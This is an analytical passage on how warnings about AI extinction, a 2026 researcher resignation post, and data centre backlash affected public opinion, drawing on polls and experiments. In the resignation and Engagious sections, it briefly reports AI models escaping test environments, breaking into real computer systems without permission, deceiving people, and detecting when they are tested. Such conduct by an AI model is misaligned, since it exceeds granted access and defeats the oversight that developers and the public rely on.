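Yet support did not change significantly for the 15 specific policies Hatz and colleagues asked about, which included audits of hiring software, stricter privacy rules and a tax on robots. Officials' expectations of how AI would affect jobs, democracy or the risk of war by 2050 did not change significantly either. Each official saw only some of these questions, which made small changes harder to detect. Still, support for regulation in general rose 18 points with no comparable rise for any specific policy,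 which suggests that officials agreed more on the need for regulation than on what it should include.

The study did not measure officials' exposure to news. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in regulation, but they cannot rule out other influences between the surveys. The second survey was under way when the extinction statement came out on 30 May. Comparing officials who answered before and after that date might have isolated the statement's effect, though each group would have been small.

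According to Hatz and colleagues, state legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, a 440% increase on the year before, and 14 became law. Many of these laws dealt with specific uses such as police software, the profiling of consumers and faked videos in political advertisements. The number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 to 181, but Congress passed no comprehensive law. In October President Joe Biden issued an executive order with new safety standards. None of these measures imposed the pause that the March letter had demanded.

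The European Union passed a comprehensive law, the AI Act, in 2024. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the 2023 warnings cannot have been the reason Europe began to legislate. As with Germany's nuclear phase-out, a proposal was ready when public attention increased.

### Few people searched for "AI regulation"

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the warnings of 2023 won attention but created little lasting public interest in regulation. Their main evidence is worldwide Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, but they started from a very low base. The international AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November had little effect on these searches.

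Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they picked up after reports about the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. A small rise in searches for "AI extinction" that month also came from the much larger interest in "AI suicide".

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why the warnings had so little effect: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and have no experience that resembles an AI takeover. They acknowledge that these explanations come from research on other subjects, and they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction.

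The search data are weak evidence about opinion. Google shows searches as a proportion of the highest point on a chart, not as a count, so a large spike for one phrase flattens the lines for the others. People who want stricter rules have little reason to search for "AI regulation", and someone alarmed by Hinton would more likely search for his name. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative and warn that searches are volatile.

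The paper also cites polls in which the share of respondents worried about losing control of AI held steady at around 60%, with examples from 2023 and 2025. None of these examples predates ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether the warnings had already raised that share.

Concern jumped in 2023 and stayed high in Pew's series, which contradicts any claim that the year had no lasting effect on the public. But rather than concern, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote mainly about salience, for which they have better evidence than the searches. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's four authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. Navigator Research's figure of 7% in December 2025 is consistent with this.

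About half of Americans came to see AI as more worrying than exciting, but for more than two years hardly any of them treated it as a political priority. This combination of lasting belief and low salience is consistent with Kuran and Sunstein's account of availability cascades.

### The warnings or the product?

Pew's surveys cannot show how much of the 14-point rise came from ChatGPT and how much from the warnings, because all three warnings fell between the same two surveys. Growing awareness does not explain the rise either. In August 2023, 33% of Americans had heard a lot about AI, seven points more than before, according to Pew Research Center (2023). But people who had heard a lot were less concerned than people who had heard a little. Concern rose from 31% to 47% among those who had heard a lot and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little, according to America's New Majority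 Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*. If the only change had been that some people went from having heard a little to having heard a lot, national concern would have fallen slightly. So either what people were hearing had become more worrying, or they had begun to judge it differently.

Using ChatGPT can change how people judge AI. A person who watches a chatbot write a passable essay in seconds may begin to worry about her job without having heard of Hinton. Use also keeps AI on the minds of hundreds of millions of people, while warnings are forgotten unless they are repeated. That would help explain why concern lasted. But exposure to ChatGPT kept growing after 2023 while average concern stayed flat, so use does not steadily push everyone in one direction.

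Experience with chatbots does not seem to have reassured people either. Most adults under 30 use them, and concern has risen most in that age group since 2023. By contrast, Americans who had ridden in driverless cars were much more comfortable with them than those who had not. Passengers mainly want to know whether the car will get them there safely, but someone who finds that a chatbot works well may become more worried about what it will do to her career.

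Most of this evidence suggests that ChatGPT and the everyday news about it shifted opinion more than the extinction warnings did. The Dutch panel's views of ChatGPT were recovering when the extinction statement appeared, and Swiss acceptance of AI fell even for ordinary systems that the warnings were not about.

The best hint that the warnings had an effect of their own comes from the local American officials. In 2022, 35% of them expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative, and in 2023, 55% did. The share expecting a positive impact fell from 37% to 22%. Their forecasts for jobs and other matters up to 2050 hardly moved. The officials had therefore become more pessimistic about the long-term future, which Hinton and the signatories of the statement had been talking about. However, this comparison is less reliable than the one on regulation, because the question about overall impact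 also served as the outcome of a separate experiment within the survey.

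## The resignation post of September 2026

The extinction warnings of 2023 came so soon after ChatGPT that polls could not separate the effects of the two. A later warning can be dated to 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving because he thought AI companies were putting everyone's lives at risk. Several pollsters surveyed Americans about AI earlier that year and again that autumn.

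### What Coxon wrote

Coxon had done AI research for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Coxon expected systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

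The post revealed no accident or cover-up. In an interview reported in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners, at a time when models could already detect when someone was testing them.

His circumstances made the warning more credible. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received his shares, so he no longer stood to gain from a rise in its valuation, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

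### Colleagues and critics

Several of Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he said about their beliefs. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that staff really do believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Lichtenberg reports that Hubinger also said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

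Support came from outside Anthropic too. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warned that a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control could come very soon. Geoffrey Hinton said 10% was a not unreasonable estimate of the risk of extinction. Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down.

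Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, rejected the warning. He told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. His department was in a court dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of its models, so he was not a neutral critic. The AI researcher Gary Marcus also objected. He considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans.

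The endorsements suggest that Coxon described his colleagues' views fairly, though they don't show that the danger is as large as he said. Many Americans already accepted that such warnings were sincere. Public First polled 2,064 adults for *Politico* on 13 to 15 September, less than a week after the post. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

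### Politicians reacted before the polls

Lichtenberg recounts that within about 48 hours, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic to postpone its planned share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

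These politicians had seen the view counts, the news coverage and the researchers' statements, but they had no measured change in opinion to respond to, because Public First did not start interviewing until 13 September. The post may therefore have changed what they thought the public wanted before anyone knew whether public opinion had changed.

Congress also had bills that matched the warning, unlike when the pause letter appeared in 2023. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, responded by pointing to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would establish oversight of advanced models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have gone further by pausing advanced development until safety rules were in place. Trahan also mentioned models breaking out of their labs, so she did not present the resignation as the only reason to act.

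### Why this resignation spread

Better-known people, including Hinton, had already made Coxon's argument. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever left the company in May 2024 after disputes over safety, the same month as Jan Leike. Mrinank Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Coxon's post had far greater reach than Leike's or Sharma's. Axios put his total reach at 115 million within about a day, and Bloomberg later put it at 150 million, roughly 25 times the figure for Leike's post.

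The news over the summer probably helped. According to Huamani, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. In July, employees of AI companies published their open letter on pacing AI development. Lichtenberg notes that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and The Next Web later put their number at about 1,400.

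People who became alarmed in September may therefore have been reacting partly to the incidents rather than to the post. The incidents made it easier to believe that AI could escape human control, even if few readers had followed the details. The effect of reactor accidents on public opinion was hard to interpret for the same reason, since they gave people both frightening news and new evidence about the technology.

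Luck may have mattered as well. Lichtenberg points to research on cascades, which can start from small, arbitrary events such as the timing of a platform's algorithm or a few large accounts sharing a post early. If that happened here, the gap between Sharma's 1 million views and Coxon's 150 million is weak evidence of which was more persuasive.

Lichtenberg attributes the post's reach mainly to a public that was already receptive, because a backlash against data centres had made AI unpopular. If that is right, a poll taken afterwards would find a worried public, but some of that worry would have existed before the post and helped it spread.

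### What people thought before 8 September

Americans already supported more regulation by a wide margin. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens whether AI should be more or less regulated. Three-quarters said more, including 48% who said "much more", and only 4% said less. Another 9% wanted no change and 11% were not sure, so by this measure the post could not have created many new supporters.

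The majority for regulation was smaller when a question mentioned a tradeoff. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59% said AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The share of Americans who were angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, shortly before the post.

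The most careful baseline is a panel survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) compares about 1,300 adults questioned between 17 February and 20 March with a similar number questioned between 16 June and 19 July. 1,241 people took part both times.

The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in the first survey and 68% in the second, a difference that is not statistically significant. Among people who took both surveys, the share rose by 3.4 points, with a range from a 0.3-point fall to a 7.1-point rise. Support for regulation may already have been rising slowly before Coxon's post. The 76% in Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's October survey came from a different poll, so it does not show how support changed after July.

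### The same questions before and after

Few pollsters asked exactly the same question before and after the post. The table combines results from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Navigator Research. The Quinnipiac dates are publication dates.

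| Pollster and answer | Earlier (%) | September or October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: liberals concerned that AI will end humanity | 42 (2023) | 61 (September) |
| YouGov: conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity | 45 (2023) | 44 (September) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44 (April 2025), 55 (30 March 2026) | 53 (30 September) |
| Navigator: want more regulation of AI | 60 (December 2025) | 66 (October) |
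| Navigator: AI among the top five issues | 7 (December 2025), 11 (August 2026) | 16 (September), 21 (October) |

Quinnipiac's polling counts against a large general effect. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year before March 2026. Three weeks after the post, it was two points lower than in March, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. The share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities had also risen before the post, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

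The harm question is about daily life, though, while Coxon wrote about extinction. Someone could finish the post frightened of what AI might do by 2030 and still expect it to be useful at work next week. Quinnipiac's result makes it unlikely that the post turned the public against AI in general, but it does not rule out a change in how people saw the most extreme risk.

Navigator's two polls, taken ten months apart, show a six-point rise in support for regulation but not when it happened. If support rose evenly over that period, less than one point of the increase came after 8 September. It could also have risen mostly in the last month, or mostly in the spring.

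There are signs of a similar trend in Britain. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as a series of warnings about AI. An increase that a pollster reports within days of an event has probably been building since the previous survey, so the poll is weak evidence that the warnings raised concern.

### Fear of extinction fell before it rose

In a spring 2023 YouGov poll not shown in the table, taken soon after the pause letter, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. The preceding question mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which may have raised the figure, but a second poll that month with modified wording got about the same result.

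By the end of 2024, concern about extinction had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) reported that it was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. Fear of extinction apparently faded within two years of the first warnings, then grew again more than a year before Coxon's post. General concern about AI, by contrast, rose in 2023 and stayed up in Pew's series.

The 19-point rise among liberals is the largest change in the table, but it covers about three years. Most of that time passed before the post, whether YouGov's latest interviews came before or after 8 September. Over those years, Donald Trump returned to office, his administration supported rapid AI development, and data centres spread. The figures for conservatives also leave out any movement during the period. Conservatives may have become less worried by 2024, as the country did overall, and more worried since.

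If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, a 19-point rise among them adds only about five points to the national average. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023, so a rise concentrated among liberals also suggests that people judged the danger partly through their politics.

Many conservatives still saw a risk, however. In the *Politico* poll, 60% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters. The parties differed more on whether the risks of AI were very serious. In an *Economist*/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said they were, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

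### Polls with no earlier reading

Many of the most striking figures from September came from questions that the pollster had not asked before, or had worded differently. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That figure is not directly comparable with YouGov's 43% from June 2025, because YouGov asked about AI causing "the end of the human race", and Quinnipiac's wording describes a much easier worry to admit to.

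Estimates of how many people wanted a pause varied for a similar reason. In the *Politico* poll, 48% said AI was good enough and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some of the *Politico* respondents who backed a pause might have preferred a slowdown if Public First had offered one.

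The AP-NORC poll on the speed of AI development and the Harris poll on a new regulator were also single readings, and both were consistent with a public that wanted more caution. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. That question did include a trade-off, but large majorities had also wanted more regulation in the spring, so the events of September may not have influenced the result.

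One Quinnipiac result suggests that Coxon's particular fear had not displaced others. When asked to choose, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI systems doing so. The post, the summer incidents and most of the researchers' statements had been about autonomous systems.

### Data centres became unpopular first

The rival explanation for the public mood is the backlash against data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Lichtenberg cites tracking by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, which all found that opinion turned in February and March 2026. Americans went from a roughly even split between support, opposition and no clear view to majority opposition, and no single video or post set off the change.

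Annenberg's panel recorded much of the change. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Most respondents were the same people both times, so a change in who answered cannot explain the rise. Strong opposition increased from 31% to 44%, which accounts for the whole rise. Opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, whereas fear of extinction had risen only among liberals.

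Electricity bills are the most likely cause. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 77% were worried that data centres would raise electricity rates. In Annenberg's first survey, 38% expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs and 14% expected a positive one. People can notice a higher bill without having an opinion about superintelligence. They could also fight a specific project near their home, as with fracking. The research group Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026.

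Politicians had also acted before September. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania took steps to pause or restrict data centres, though both the Texas Republican and the Pennsylvania Democrat had previously welcomed the industry.

This explains the timing of the backlash better than the post does, but not the whole backlash. While opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in Annenberg's panel, the share wanting the government to do more about AI barely moved. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. People apparently turned against data centres without changing their view of AI. If so, it is hard to attribute all of the rise in support for regulation that Navigator found to data centres, just as it is hard to attribute it to the post.

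### Few voters put AI first

Before the post, people could fear extinction from AI and still treat it as a minor political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument* between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

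The title's "don't care" may be too harsh. A voter who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may see no candidate who could prevent it, or may be more worried about next month's rent. Some respondents may have agreed that extinction was likely without thinking much about it. Any of these would produce high concern and low salience.

Salience did rise in the autumn, with Navigator's top-five figure up ten points between August and October. Even with only 1,000 respondents per survey and a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error on that difference would be about four points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But other issues remained far more important. Inflation was the top issue in a YouGov poll of 2 to 5 October, less than a month after the post (*Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue*, 2026). Late that month, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities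 in Gallup's survey (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that an AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

After the midterm elections of 3 November, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote, and AI came last, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). This does not contradict Navigator's 21%, because many people who would include AI in a list of five issues would not name it as the one that decided their vote. Neither figure is comparable with *The Argument*'s 6%, for which respondents listed two issues.

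### Data centres on the ballot

The same voters voted against data centres when they could vote on them separately. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which let people restrict data centres without ranking AI above inflation or changing party. The 41 places were not typical of the country, since someone in each had cared enough to force a vote. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that exit polls also found large majorities against data centres in voters' own communities.

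Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans had also campaigned for tough limits on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that opposition to data centres helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress, while well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. But AI ranked last among voters' reasons in Cygnal's poll, so these candidates probably owed their wins more to the economy than to their position on data centres.

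Little of this can be traced to Coxon. Campaigners usually have to qualify a local measure weeks or months before an election, so most of the 41 campaigns must have begun before his post. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at a *Newsweek* discussion that voters were not angry about any one thing happening with AI, but felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". But the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said at the same event that AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties. Both were describing impressions rather than survey results.

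### What the post may have added

The best evidence that the post changed public opinion is when AI became more salient. In Navigator's polls, the share ranking AI among the top five issues rose by four points in the eight months from December to August, then by ten in the next two months. The post, which had 150 million views and was followed by weeks of coverage, is an obvious possible cause of the faster rise.

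Other events besides the post could explain the ten-point rise. Candidates were campaigning on data centres in the same weeks. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had called for slower development of advanced AI, which may have impressed people who had never heard of Coxon. The summer incidents were still in the news. And if Navigator's September interviews took place in the first days of the month, half of the rise came before the post.

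The evidence that the post increased support for regulation is much weaker. Most Americans already wanted more regulation, support had risen only modestly since December, and no poll shows that the rise came after 8 September. The post might have made existing supporters feel more strongly, but to show that, YouGov would have to repeat its April question and find that more than 48% now wanted AI "much more" regulated.

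Annenberg is best placed to settle some of this because it interviewed the same 1,241 people twice before the post. If it interviewed them again, it could compare those who had heard of Coxon with those who had not, adjusting for their views in the spring and summer. The comparison would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who follow AI news would still be more likely to have seen the post. It would at least show whether individuals had changed their minds, and another round after September 2027 would show whether those changes had lasted.

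## Experiments on messages about AI

Polls could not separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of other news about AI. Experiments can isolate the effect of a message because researchers choose at random who sees it.

### Warnings move beliefs more than policy views

In one of the most direct tests, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on the dangers of AI, another read a similar article on its benefits, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. Everyone then answered the same questions on seven-point scales.

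The warning lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points. It also raised the importance people attached to federal regulation, but only by 0.21 points, or 3.5% of the length of the scale. The article on benefits increased support for development by 0.24 points and had no detectable effect on views of regulation.

These figures may be slightly off because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so it still included some hasty participants of the kind removed from the other groups. Everyone also took an attention check, which will have reduced this difference.

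Shorter messages have had smaller effects. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) showed some people one sentence saying, among other things, that AI could end humanity. Of those who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages about energy use, the subject closest to the dispute over data centres. One group of its 2,142 American participants read that AI consumes as much energy as some countries, another read that it saves energy, and a third group read no message. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message worsened people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, and the positive one improved it by 21.

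Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies changed much less. The negative message raised it by 5.4 points on another 200-point scale, where the control group already averaged 42. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.027. A two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The positive message lowered support by 4.2 points, which was not significant even on the one-sided test.

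People can accept a new fact about AI without drawing a conclusion about the law. Someone who learns that AI uses a lot of electricity may think that companies should pay for it or that engineers will solve the problem. Support was also already high, which left fewer people to convince.

### More people want politicians to intervene, but few sign a petition

The largest experiment on a single message concerned jobs. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read either no statement or one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictional politician. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and promised to promote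 the technology, and the balanced one combined the two.

In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The 6.7-point increase is about as large as the whole rise in support for regulation that Navigator Research found between December 2025 and October 2026.

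But people who want politicians to "intervene" may not want restrictions, since a subsidy for AI is also an intervention. When Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies, support for stronger regulation and for breaking up large technology companies rose slightly after all three statements, even the optimistic one. Local American officials had also become more supportive of regulation in general, but not of specific policies.

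The experiment also measured whether people would act. Participants could choose one of three real petitions on Change.org, and about 43% said they would sign one. Only around 3% then did. The pessimistic statement made people no more willing to sign, and the optimistic and balanced statements made them about three points less willing. The claim in the paper's subtitle that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation therefore holds only for the optimistic and balanced statements.

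The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic, while the optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. On a subject where few people have firm opinions, a message can apparently sway those who disagree with it, not just harden existing views.

### Extinction stories and present harms

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Participants read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of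 the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 and was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

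Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence that these headlines distracted people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result fell just short of significance after correction. The third experiment, which was larger, found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be due to chance. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing present harms. Participants in the third experiment thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

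Extinction stories could still distract governments and funders even if they do not distract the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from describing AI as if it were human, notes that the experiments do not show how these stories affect funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

Extinction may also be a weak subject for campaigners who want people to act. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, reported a randomised trial that compared messages about different harms among 3,467 British adults. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. Trippenbach and colleagues gave campaigners similar advice, supported by a test of messages on 1,063 people.

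By the end of the British trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with 3% in the three-country experiment. Differences in procedure may explain much of this gap. Battiston and colleagues could offer the petition link only on the last screen of a long survey, and it led to a public website.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Coxon's position as an insider may have made his warning more persuasive. An experiment can separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message only if it varies both. Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed such an experiment in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, using a representative American survey and messages about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models.

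Brodeur and colleagues also varied the messenger, attributing the same information to a scientist or a journalist. The choice of messenger significantly affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, interest in buying a fridge with AI. But neither messenger was an insider with something to lose, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of resignations.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides weaker evidence on messengers. The American research firm held two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they react to each part.

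The first script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and deceived people. This is known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Engagious reports that the story had a sizeable effect and that many participants were horrified. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, though they preferred specific measures, such as a switch to turn AI off in a crisis, to "more regulation".

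An incident may well persuade people who distrust executives. But Engagious did not randomly assign the scripts, and it changed other parts of them between rounds. For example, the second script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. The firm's summary gives no numbers and does not name a client, so readers cannot tell how large the effect was or whether whoever paid for the research wanted a particular answer.

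Most participants had not heard of the incident before their session. If they were typical, the summer's incidents had done little by late August to prepare the public for Coxon's post.

### Working for an algorithm

Many people now deal with AI directly, as well as hearing messages about it. Margalit and Raviv ran a field experiment that assigned direct experience with AI at random to rule out self-selection.

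The researchers recruited American workers in February 2023 from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 1,502 completed all three surveys. After the first survey, the workers learned whether they had got a task paying $3 or a less attractive one paying $1. Some were told that an algorithm had assigned the tasks, and others that a named staff member had. The work was in fact the same for everyone. Each worker read and rated eight short expert comments, which were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about fashion.

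Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer asked the workers whether governments should use algorithms instead of officials for decisions such as parole, food aid and police patrols. Having had an algorithm as a boss had no detectable effect on their views, whether it had given them the better task or the worse one. The workers had noticed the algorithm, since those under it were less satisfied and put in less effort.

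The comments did change their views. Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who read positive comments were 12 points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement, for example against illegal building. Those who read negative comments were 8 points less likely. Sceptics of AI also became more favourable after reading about its benefits. Opinions on parole and other punishments barely changed.

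Experience may still matter in other cases. Losing $2 to an algorithm is much milder than losing a job to one, and the workers had little reason to connect it with parole. The field experiment also measured views on governments using AI, not on rules for AI companies. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) in which people watched language models perform the main task of their own occupation. This affected their support for regulating AI and taxing automation, perhaps because the experience was clearly linked to those policies.

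### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University heard Nate Soares argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The hour-long event consisted of a short talk, a conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

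The average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies continue largely unimpeded, rose by 6 points, from about 51% to 57%, and 61% of participants did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could move only from one range to another.

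The people newest to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

This study had no control group, so it was not an experiment. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these problems, and also that people may have felt pressure to report more concern just after a talk about it. One of the two researchers was also the speaker. The study shows that some interested people raised their estimates that evening, but not what the talk would do to the general public or whether anyone still held the new view a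 month later.

### How fast persuasion fades

Effects measured within minutes of a message nearly always shrink. Four experiments on other political subjects give an idea of how quickly:

- *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up people whom an AI or a human persuader had tried to convince in a written conversation.
- In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), people had a five-minute chat with a bot from the opposing political side, and researchers measured how warmly they felt towards that side.
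- *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) includes a pilot with 4,423 people, in which a chatbot argued that social media was good for mental health whenever the subject came up.
- A 2021 experiment showed Americans a clip from the left-leaning news channel MSNBC in favour of breaking up large technology companies, and counted how many companies they wanted to break up.

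| Message | Effect at first | Effect later | Time between | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with an AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | about 10 months | 14% |
| Conversation with a human persuader | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | about 10 months | 5% |
| Chat with a bot from the other side | 0.39 standard deviations | 0.08 | 1 week | 21% |
| Chatbot on social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.03 | 9 weeks | 18% |
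| MSNBC clip | 0.49 companies | 0.23 | 1 week | 47% |
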